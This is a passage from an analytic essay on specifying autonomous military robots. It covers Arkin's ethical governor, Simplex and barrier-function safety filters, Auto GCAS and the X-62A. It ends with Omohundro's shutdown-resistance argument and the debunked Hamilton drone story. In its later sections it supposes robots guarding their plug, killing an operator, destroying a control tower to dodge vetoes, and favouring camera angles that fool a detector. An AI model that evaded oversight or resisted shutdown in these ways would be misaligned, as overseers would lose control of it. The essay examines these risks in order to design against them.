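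This may be the right decision, since the blood could save several lives. But a designer who thought a penalty of 5,000 would act as a ban was mistaken, because a valuable enough load will outweigh any finite penalty. A hard constraint would stop the gun from firing over people, whatever the robot carried.

The robot never knows for certain that a field is empty. If the constraint required certainty, the gun would never fire, so the designers have to write something like "do not fire if the chance of a person below exceeds 1%". Somebody has to choose that number, as with the cost. The constraint also works only if the robot's estimate is right. If a farmer is asleep under a tarpaulin and the detector puts the chance of a person at 0.3%, the gun may fire without breaking its rule. A cost of 5,000 points would fail in the same way, since the expected cost would be only 15 points. But people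 tend to trust a rule that contains the word "never", and they may forget that it depends on a detector.

Constraints can also conflict. If the robot may neither stop on the shelled road nor leave it, and a fallen tree blocks the way, it has no permitted action left. Designers need to specify a default for such cases. For most weapons the natural default is to hold fire, but for a missile battery that protects a town, holding fire can also lead to deaths.

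Omohundro also points out that a mathematical proof that a robot will obey its constraints is only as reliable as the model of the world behind it. A capable robot that would gain by breaking a constraint has a reason to look for situations in which the model is wrong. If the gun can move its own camera and scores more points when the detector reports nobody in the field, it could learn, without any cunning, to favour camera angles that miss people. He therefore recommends combining a constraint that engineers can prove from outside with a utility function that also rewards the system for obeying it. Rewarding obedience alone isn't enough, because the system may fail to find an action that obeys, or its concept of "person" may differ from the designers'. Even a proof only makes a violation unlikely in a physical machine, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in its memory.

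### Arkin's architecture

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to build such constraints into an armed robot, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and how force may be used. The design has four components and an override, used at different stages of a mission.

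Before the mission, the *responsibility advisor* makes sure that a person knows what the robot may do and accepts responsibility for it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that works in five steps. First, the program checks the operator's identity, authorisation and date of training. The operator then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. Next, the program shows each of the robot's obligations to use force, in plain language and with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

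During the mission, *ethical behavioural control* shapes the actions the robot proposes. Designers build the limits into each behaviour from the start, so a well-designed robot would seldom propose an unlawful attack.

The *ethical governor* then checks every proposal to use lethal force before it reaches the weapon. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the procedure:

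1. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it may not attack. It can look for more information instead.
3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
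4. It checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the robot to attack this target. If they don't, the robot holds its fire, even though no prohibition applies.
5. It searches the available ways of attacking for one that is likely to succeed with the least harm to civilians and their property. If even that harm is out of proportion to the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

The governor thus applies hard constraints first, then compares the permitted attacks by the harm they would do. It never permits an attack on a hospital, however large the military gain. Step 4 is unusual and sensible. Most safety rules list what a machine must not do, so they allow anything left off the list. Arkin's robot also needs a positive reason to fire, so it usually does nothing in a case the rules don't cover.

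After an attack, the *ethical adaptor* responds to harm that the robot did not predict. Arkin explains in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that it uses a mathematical model of guilt from psychology to make such harm less likely to recur. Barker's *Robotic Guilt* summarises a New York Times account in which the program compares the destruction it predicted from a weapon with what occurred. If the difference is large enough, the guilt level passes a threshold and the robot stops using that weapon. "Guilt" here is a number that rises with the excess damage. An attack that kills exactly as many civilians as predicted does not raise it, and neither do deaths that the sensors miss.

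The *operator override* lets people overrule the governor. A single operator can forbid an attack instantly, but to permit an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must send separate coded authorisations, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge each rule that the attack would break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against permitting blocked attacks in this way, and suggest that it may be wise to leave the option out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

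The override deserves more caution than the published account gives it, because its logic is an "exclusive or", which reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the operator ordered a stop at the same instant that the governor withdrew permission by itself, the override would turn that refusal into permission to fire, unless the two-key check caught it. A separate stop command that always means "do not fire" would avoid the problem.

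### What the prototype demonstrated

Arkin's group built prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the adaptor, and ran them in a simulator. In one test of the governor, a simulated drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The group had set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have an attack to block. The governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery, which the laws of war protect as cultural property. American forces faced much the same situation in Afghanistan in 2006 and also held their fire.

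In another test, enemy vehicles stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected every attack that would have damaged either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi, because the target's priority allowed limited harm to civilians. The prototype decided how much harm was acceptable using a small table of invented values, which matched five levels of military importance against four levels of damage. The table allowed any amount of harm at the highest level of importance.

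These tests showed that a program can apply written rules consistently when given the right facts, but they did not test whether a robot could discover those facts. The simulator provided the cemetery's location and the fighters' identity, while a real drone would have to tell fighters from mourners. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately, and concede that the technology available when they wrote could not do this in most situations.

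There is even less evidence for the advisor. An experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This does not show that real operators would read them or make better decisions afterwards. Arkin and colleagues were still running experiments on that question, and they described the whole effort as a proof of concept.

### Can rules replace judgment?

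Critics object that distinction and proportionality require judgment that no rule captures. People may surrender by raising their hands, dropping a rifle, waving a shirt or simply ceasing to shoot. A rule about surrender is of no use until someone recognises that what is happening counts as surrender. Slides from an event at the ASU College of Law (2013) list two hard problems for moral machines: the more familiar one of implementing norms, and that of recognising an ethically significant situation in the first place. Perfect sensors would not settle proportionality either, since the prototype's table only recorded somebody's answer about what was proportionate.

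One of Arkin's two main replies is that many of the rules are explicit, so fairly basic logic suffices, as he told Robohub. This is convincing for a rule against attacking inside a marked cemetery, but much less so for proportionality, which has no such explicit rule. Lin and colleagues, who share Arkin's general aim, also warned that programming a robot to follow the laws of war might be harder than it looks.

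Arkin's other reply is that critics set the wrong standard. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects robots to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. He cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Robots would not act out of anger or revenge, and would not need to shoot first to protect themselves. They might also avoid the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

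Performing better than human soldiers is a reasonable standard for robots, but Arkin's evidence doesn't show that they can meet it. The survey measures soldiers' misconduct, much of it connected with anger and combat stress. A robot without anger can still mistake a farmer for a fighter, and every robot running the same software can make the same mistake. A fair comparison would need error rates for robots and soldiers in the same situations, which Arkin doesn't provide. He lists improving target discrimination and translating the law into a form machines can use among the "daunting problems remaining". The public may also want a higher standard than he proposes. In his project's opinion survey, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, but the typical respondent was a young, educated man who liked robots, so the result may not hold for everyone.

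The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody, including the commander, could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues answer that the responsibility advisor makes responsibility explicit, because a named person has read and accepted the rules. They also keep machine learning out of the ethical components so that people can inspect every rule. This helps when the fault lies in a rule that the operator read. But an operator cannot inspect a learned image classifier in the same way. If the classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, the operator, by typing their name, will have accepted blame for an error they may not have been able to foresee.

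On balance, the objection rules out letting a robot judge proportionality in an open-ended mission, but it does not rule out the governor. A check that can only block attacks is worth having even if it recognises just some of the unlawful ones, provided that nobody takes its failure to block an attack as legal approval. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* holds that moral autonomy requires a robot to have motivations of its own, and treats Arkin's design as falling short of it. This is a fair description, but the shortfall is hardly a defect in a weapon, because a commander needs a machine that keeps to the limits people set for it.

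### What the specifier has to decide

Whoever specifies the supply robot and its gun has to assign each consideration to the utility function, the constraints, or the decisions left to a person. The utility function should cover things the commander is willing to trade against each other, such as delivery time, fuel, ammunition and the value of the robot itself. It should also include the risk to everyone the robot could hurt, even people a constraint already protects. Otherwise, when several actions satisfy the constraint, the robot has no reason to prefer the one that puts those people at least risk. The commander should approve the weights, because a programmer has no authority to decide how to weigh minutes of delay against a villager's broken leg.

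A limit belongs among the constraints if the commander would not trade it for anything and the robot can reliably check it. The boundary on the map, the thirty-minute limit and the restriction to aircraft all qualify. "Do not cause excessive harm" does not qualify, because the robot has no way to check whether harm is excessive. Writing it into the software would not constrain the robot and would give the false impression that the problem had been solved.

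A person should make decisions that depend on facts the robot lacks. These include how much a target matters to the commander's plan, whether the gun may operate near a particular village, and what to do in a situation the designers did not foresee. The specification has to state when the robot must request a decision and what it does until it receives one.

Specification errors will still remain, but designers can detect some of them. They can add a school bus to a simulated scene and check whether the score of any action changes. If it doesn't, the utility function omits the children on the bus. They can also give the planner more computing time. If its score rises while experienced officers like its choices less, the function is probably wrong. Other warning signs are a robot that keeps operating just inside a limit, wreckage that keeps falling on the same field that the function omits,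 and a score that improves whenever a camera points away from people. Once the robot is deployed, the clearest sign may be the log of overrides. A single override may be a mistake, but if different operators keep stopping the gun in the same kind of situation, they probably care about something the designers left out.

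## Keeping the robot out of danger

A shell can destroy a supply robot on the road. The robot can also run over a villager or arrive too late to help the platoon it supplies. A measure against one of these dangers can increase another, though people tend to call all of them "safety" problems. Waiting under cover protects the robot but delays its delivery of water. If the robot swerves around a shell hole to save a wheel, it may hit someone walking beside the road.

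When dangers to people, the mission and the robot conflict, protecting people should come first, then the mission, then the robot. The army bought the robot to carry out missions, so it makes little sense to give up a mission to save the robot, unless losing the robot would do more harm to later missions. Where the robot can reliably detect people, designers should protect them with a hard constraint.

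The order of priorities is less clear when the mission protects people. If wounded soldiers are waiting for blood, a delay may kill them, and the commander should weigh their lives against the risk to villagers on the road. Losing the robot can also endanger people, for example if its battery burns in a village or the enemy captures its gun.

### Putting a price on the robot

Designers can weigh the loss of the robot against delay to the mission by assigning a dollar value, V, to the robot and whatever it carries. Suppose a road takes 10 minutes, with an 8% risk of losing the robot, and a track through the woods takes 25 minutes, with a 1% risk. Each minute of delay costs $1,000.

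expected cost of the road = $10,000 + 0.08 × V

expected cost of the track = $25,000 + 0.01 × V

The track costs $15,000 more in delay than the road but reduces the risk of loss by seven percentage points. The track is therefore the better choice once V exceeds $15,000 ÷ 0.07, or about $214,000. If a new robot costs $150,000 and the load is cheap, the robot should take the road.

If the robot is destroyed, the army also loses the missions it could have carried out later. But adding the value of those missions to V can keep the robot in the depot forever, so that it never carries them out. Suppose a delivery is worth $40,000 minus the cost of the delay, which leaves $15,000 by the track. A robot with a 1% risk of being destroyed on each trip lasts 100 trips on average, so its future deliveries are worth $1.5 million. Adding the hardware brings V to $1.65 million. The robot now prefers the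 track to the road, but it prefers staying in the depot to either, because a 1% chance of losing $1.65 million costs $16,500 on average and the delivery earns only $15,000.

Counting all those missions as lost overvalues the robot, because a replacement can take over. If one arrives after two missed deliveries, the loss is about $150,000 + 2 × $15,000 = $180,000, and the road is the right choice again. If the factory takes months and the unit misses 60 deliveries, V is $1.05 million, and the robot should take the track. The right value of V therefore depends on how many spare robots the army has, and somebody needs to update it as stocks change. A goal-driven robot may also protect itself without anyone having programmed it to, but here the designers would have caused the excessive caution themselves by setting V too high.

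Overstating the robot's value also makes its gun more dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an approaching drone is hostile, that a hostile drone would destroy the robot, and that the designers put the cost of shooting down a harmless drone at $50,000. If the robot is valued at $180,000, holding fire costs $36,000 on average and firing costs $40,000, so the robot holds fire. If it is valued at $1.65 million, holding fire costs $330,000 on average, so the robot shoots at a drone that is probably harmless.

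### An expendable robot can hold fire

Arkin sees an ethical advantage in robots being expendable. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is an enemy may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. Arkin argues that a robot does not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and that a commander can sacrifice it without reservation. The robot can therefore wait until it has identified the target, since waiting too long would lose the army a machine rather than a soldier.

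This argument is good when only the robot is at risk, but much weaker when soldiers walk beside the robot, because holding fire then risks their lives too. It also depends on the army's willingness to lose robots, and a unit with one robot and no replacement will be tempted to assign it a high value. Designers can protect the advantage Arkin describes with a separate rule that the robot's own value never counts as a reason to fire at something the robot has not identified.

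### The safety filter

A penalty for risk helps the robot decide which risks are worth taking, but it does not help when the robot's driving software makes a mistake. If that software learned from examples, engineers cannot predict all its mistakes by reading the code, but they can add a safety filter. This is a simple, checked controller that overrides the main one when the robot is about to leave a safe region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the main designs.

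The oldest of these is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). A main controller drives the robot, and a backup controller can do little except bring it to safety. A monitor checks the robot's position, speed and next command, and a switch gives control to the backup when the monitor detects that the command would take the robot out of the safe region. On the supply robot, the main controller could be a neural network, and the backup could simply brake in a straight line.

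Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h). Its brakes slow it by 3 m/s every second, and they take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor's decision.

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 6 × 0.2 + 36 ÷ 6 = 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 m

The filter must act when the wall is at least 7.2 metres away. Doubling the speed to 12 m/s quadruples the braking part of that distance and raises the total to 26.4 metres.

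The safe region excludes states in which the robot has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid doing so. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't crashed, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. A filter therefore has to act before a violation occurs, by keeping the robot out of every state from which one is inevitable.

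### Braking gradually

A Simplex filter can be abrupt because it leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. If it returns control as soon as the robot is safe again, it may switch rapidly between the main and backup controllers. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out brakes. Designers can prevent it by keeping the backup in control until the robot meets a separate condition, such as coming to a complete stop.

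Control barrier functions offer a smoother method. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed it with cars in mind. The designer writes a function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the robot and the wall, leaving out the delay for simplicity, h is the spare distance:

h = distance to the wall − speed² ÷ 6

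The filter then limits how fast the spare distance may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a number that the designer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may use up its spare distance at a rate of at most half of what remains per second. With some algebra, this becomes a limit on the robot's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ −3 + 1.5 × h ÷ speed

At 6 m/s and 18 metres from the wall, h is 12 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the robot may keep its speed but not increase it. At the same speed and 12 metres away, it has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. At 6 metres, it has no spare distance left and has to brake at the full 3 m/s². The filter picks the command closest to the main controller's among those that satisfy the limit, so it leaves the main controller's command unchanged if that command is already safe.

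Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier-function filters eliminate chattering but need more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead lists chattering among the problems of these filters, and recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power and little time. For a slow ground vehicle that can stop almost anywhere, Simplex seems the better starting point because engineers have only a short piece of software to check.

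### What engineers can prove

A Simplex filter provably keeps the robot in the safe region if the robot starts there and braking from anywhere in the region keeps it there. At each step, the filter either passes on a command that it has checked will keep the robot in the region, or brakes. Either way, the robot is still in the region at the next step, where the same reasoning applies, so it never leaves.

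This proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it still holds if engineers replace a learned controller with a new one, or even if the controller is malicious. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues attacked the neural network that controlled a simulated local power grid, and their filter still kept the grid safe.

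Engineers don't always need to prove the backup safe in advance either. The filter can simulate the backup's manoeuvre before accepting each new command. If the backup fails to find a safe manoeuvre, the robot can follow the last one that passed the check. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a case study in which this method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

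The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. In the braking example, these include the strength of the brakes, the length of the delay, an accurate distance reading and a stationary wall. On a wet road, the brakes may slow the robot at only 2 m/s². The robot then needs 10.2 metres to stop, and if the filter does not command braking until 7.2 metres from the wall, the robot hits it at about 3.5 m/s. This can happen without any software malfunction, and the proof is still valid for a dry road.

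Designers can assume the brakes are as weak as they could plausibly be, or calculate every position the robot might reach under a range of disturbances. Both approaches make the filter more cautious. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when disturbances affect the robot's motion, a barrier function can keep it inside a region somewhat larger than the original one, so designers have to leave a margin when they define the original region.

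There may also be no command that satisfies all of a barrier-function filter's limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen when the safety limits demand more than the motors or brakes can deliver. For certain simple systems, the paper derives tests that designers can use beforehand to identify where it cannot happen. More complicated systems still need a backup such as full braking. The robot can also get stuck, because the filter can create unwanted resting points and endless loops, the subject of *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025). For example, if the planner pushes forward while the filter holds the robot back, the robot can remain stopped behind a fallen tree, exposed to shelling.

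### The record of the F-16 system

The best evidence that safety filters work in military machines comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which acts as a filter on human pilots. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The system continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it is almost too late to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

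In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system took control and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the company that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because one page is older than the other. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't give a success rate. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of crashes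 in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Other air forces evidently find the record convincing. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit a similar system to its F-16s, according to the newspaper Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

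The developers ranked the system's three main requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt its manoeuvre. To avoid interfering with the pilot, it must not act during landings, and the pilot can switch it off.

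The order makes sense because users switch off a filter that annoys them. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a sudden climb with no ground in the way, would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

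A supply robot cannot copy this order unchanged, because it has no driver to interfere with and it shares the road with people on foot. Its filter should put preventing collisions with people above avoiding nuisance stops. With bushes and fences, the designers can accept an occasional scratch in return for fewer stops. The F-16 system also has an easier problem, since it avoids mountains at mapped locations, while the robot must avoid villagers who move around.

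### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has also let neural networks fly behind a filter. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control software. In December 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the Air Force let programs trained by machine learning fly it. In September 2023, these programs fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

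According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The system first proved effective in the late 1990s, and the school kept it unchanged for the machine-learned pilots. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called these pilots "completely unproven robots", but said the trips kept the risk of each test no greater than that of normal F-16 flying.

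Because the filter stayed the same, the engineers could change almost everything else. They made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat through a series of combat manoeuvres, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight, according to the 310th Space Wing.

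This is good evidence that a filter can make it reasonable to test a learned controller on a real aircraft, but weaker evidence about the controllers themselves. The pilots didn't use their switch, but we can't tell from that how often the controllers came close to one of the 200 limits, and a few dozen flights are far too few to prove safety statistically.

The programs also had an early specification error. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The team added one before the live flights. The real aircraft still behaved somewhat differently from the simulated one, which DARPA (2023) said was expected.

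The main difference between the X-62A and the supply robot is that a human pilot takes control of the X-62A after a safety trip. The supply robot has nobody on board, and its operator may be out of contact, so its backup has to bring it to a safe state and keep it there by itself.

### How avoidance fails

A filter makes a false trip when it intervenes without a real danger. Even an accurate detector can produce many false trips because it makes so many checks. If the robot checks its path ten times a second and mistakes tall grass for a person once in 100,000 checks, it will stop for no reason about every three hours. Requiring several detections in a row reduces false trips but delays the filter's response. At 6 m/s, each extra 0.1 seconds adds 0.6 metres to the distance at which the filter must act. Designers have to trade false trips against missed people, and a commander whose robot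 keeps stopping under fire will be tempted to have someone disconnect the filter.

Sensor errors can make an otherwise perfect filter fail. If the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by one metre, the filter acts at 6.2 metres instead of 7.2, and the robot hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. A filter that uses the same sensors as the main controller may be subject to the same errors, so adding a second, independent sensor often helps more than improving the filter.

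Auto GCAS checks its inputs and does not act if it finds a failure, because a faulty navigation system could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This leaves the aircraft unprotected just when something has gone wrong. After an F-16 crashed off Taiwan in January 2026, many people asked why it did not yet have the system. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, which couldn't have acted if the mission computer that supplies its data had failed. Switching off is acceptable when a conscious pilot is flying, but a robot whose filter has failed should stop, or move slowly to cover if it can still do so safely.

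The filter does not protect the robot from hazards missing from its model. Auto GCAS, for example, does not prevent collisions between aircraft. According to AFRL, the US Air Force lost about one F-16 a year on average to such collisions. The laboratory has developed a system to prevent both ground and midair collisions, but said it could not be fielded until a suitable data link between aircraft was available. Similarly, a filter that keeps the robot from hitting walls does not protect it from mines, weak bridges or shells.

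If a person steps out from behind a wall four metres ahead, a robot moving at 6 m/s cannot stop in time, however good its filter is. The designers can avoid this by programming the robot to treat every blind corner as if somebody were standing behind it. To stop within four metres, the robot has to slow to about 4.3 m/s. This makes the trip slower on a road lined with walls, and the commander should know that before relying on the arrival time.

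Two filters can also require conflicting actions. Suppose one keeps the robot inside its permitted area, the other prevents collisions, and a child runs out near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design that deals with the most urgent threat first, even if the aircraft then enters forbidden airspace. The robot should likewise leave its area to avoid the child, but its gun must switch off as soon as it crosses the boundary.

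An enemy can exploit a robot that always avoids danger in the same way. If the enemy knows that the robot stops for people and obstacles, a log or a dummy on the road is enough to halt it within range of their guns. Designers face a conflict because a simple, fixed manoeuvre is the easiest to verify but also the easiest for an attacker to predict. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that adding a filter gives hackers another component to attack.

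The robot should not be allowed to drive at anything that might be a decoy, because some apparent decoys will turn out to be people. Designers can instead give the backup several safe manoeuvres, such as reversing along the road the robot has just checked. The robot can also alert its operator when it has to stop unusually often in one place. The commander can send it by a different route each day, which makes it harder for an enemy to know where to put the log.

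## Why a goal-driven robot may resist being stopped

The supply robot brakes for a wall because its designers gave it a safety filter. A goal-driven robot may also protect itself in ways that nobody programmed, including against the people in charge of it. This claim is the most disputed part of Omohundro's argument about autonomous systems.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes the case with a robot that has nothing to do with war. Its utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. When nervous onlookers ask about safety, he writes, roboticists often answer "We can always unplug it!" But an unplugged robot wins no games. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

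1. The robot picks the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility function counts only games won, so letting the roboticist unplug it earns nothing.
3. The robot's beliefs include the fact that somebody may unplug it, and that it would then win no more games.
4. The robot can do something that makes unplugging less likely, at a cost smaller than the gain.

If all four are true, leaving the plug unguarded is not the best action, and preventing the unplugging becomes an instrumental goal. The fourth premise comes down to a comparison:

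reduction in the chance of being stopped × utility still to be gained > cost of acting

Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays plugged in. Guarding the plug would reduce the chance of unplugging from 10% to zero, but the robot would lose 20 wins by doing so. Guarding would save 100 wins on average, so the robot would guard the plug. If it expected only 100 more wins, guarding would save 10, and the robot would leave the plug alone.

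Omohundro goes further and argues that if the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it gains more by killing him than by guarding the plug once. The robot kills because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, not out of anger or fear. The supply robot's first utility function had a similar gap, with no term for the villager's cart. This conclusion requires more than the milder one, because the robot must have a means of killing, which an armed robot has and a chess computer on a desk lacks, and must predict that using it will work.

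The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal. The chess robot would resist a new utility function that also rewarded checkers, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows exceptions when the alternative is worse, and suggests that a defeated military system would accept a modified goal rather than be completely destroyed.

Eshelman and Derrick repeated for military readers his 2008 prediction that such a system "will resist being turned off", which he qualified with "without special precautions". The qualification matters because designers choose the utility function and so can make the second premise false.

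### Self-protection that nobody programmed

When designers protect a robot on purpose, they set a penalty for losing it or add a filter. They can look up the penalty and change it, but they have no such setting for instrumental self-protection, which arises because the robot needs to keep running to achieve its goal.

The supply robot's choice of route shows this. Suppose the designers decide that the robot is expendable and delete the 50-point penalty for losing it. The road now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70, and the track 0.9 × 80 = 72. The robot still takes the safer track, because a destroyed robot delivers nothing. Giving the robot's survival no value of its own therefore does not remove the self-preservation that Arkin thought unnecessary.

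The result is harmless here, but instrumental self-protection covers anything that would prevent the delivery, whereas a filter covers only the hazards its designers had in mind. A shell that wrecks the robot and a sergeant who halts it both reduce the delivery score to zero, so the utility function treats them the same. Designers are also less likely to find this problem by testing. They drive the robot at a wall to check the collision filter because they know they built one, but they may never check for a tendency they did not build.

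### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In 2023 a story spread that seemed to confirm Omohundro's argument with a real weapon. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. Willison (2023) quotes the society's original summary of the talk. It described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final "go" or "no-go". According to the summary, training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, so the drone treated the "no-go" decisions as interference and attacked the operator.

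In the second part of the story, which the fact-checkers at PolitiFact also recount, the drone received further training not to kill the operator. It then destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to control it.

None of this happened. The War Zone, a defence news site that had reported the talk, added an update in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied running any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton said that the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact could not verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, or learn where the thought experiment came from, but found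 no evidence that the incident had occurred.

The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave. Whoever made it up decided that the drone could attack its operator, that this would end the vetoes, and that destroyed sites would still earn points afterwards. A real simulation could have tested whether a learning program discovers such an attack by trial and error. Even then, the result would depend on whether the programmers had included the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy.

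Hamilton is right that we don't need an experiment to see that a badly written score can favour the attack. But we can't calculate from the score alone how likely a real drone would be to find and carry out the attack.

### What a veto costs the drone

Suppose the drone in the story earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator vetoes strikes on three of them. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys the vetoes and 100 if it ignores them.

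The obvious remedy is to penalize the drone for each vetoed site it destroys. If the penalty is x points, the drone scores 100 − 3x by ignoring all three vetoes and 70 by obeying them, so it does better to obey only if x is greater than 10. For example, disobeying scores 73 with a 9-point penalty and 67 with an 11-point penalty.

This works only if the drone cannot avoid the penalty. Suppose a veto counts only once the drone has received it, and the drone can destroy the tower before the vetoes arrive:

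| What the drone does | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 11 per ignored veto |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 |
| Receives the vetoes and ignores them | 100 | 67 |
| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 |

A larger penalty for ignoring vetoes does not change the last row. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator does not change it either, because the drone attacks the tower instead. If the designers penalise that too, the drone can fly behind a hill where the radio does not reach. Preventing the three vetoes is worth 30 points, so the drone will use any method that loses it fewer points than that.

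A penalty also has less effect if the scoring system misses some ignored vetoes. If it detects only one in ten, the penalty has to be 100 points to have the same effect as a 10-point penalty that is always applied. If it detects none, no penalty is large enough to deter the robot.

The drone gains from attacking the tower only because it earns points for sites that nobody has approved. If only approved sites counted, a drone without a link would earn nothing, so it would have a reason to keep the tower standing. It would also have a reason to get as many approvals as possible, for example by showing the operator only the evidence for attacking. The Pentagon's limit on what a semi-autonomous weapon may engage affects the drone's choices only if engineers build that limit into the software or hardware.

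### How many goals favour staying on?

One chess robot cannot show what happens with other goals, but Omohundro makes a much broader claim. *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a press release from the publisher of his 2014 paper, quotes him as writing that most simple utility functions "will cause harmful behaviour". Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a narrower result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) by holding a machine's surroundings fixed and varying its goal.

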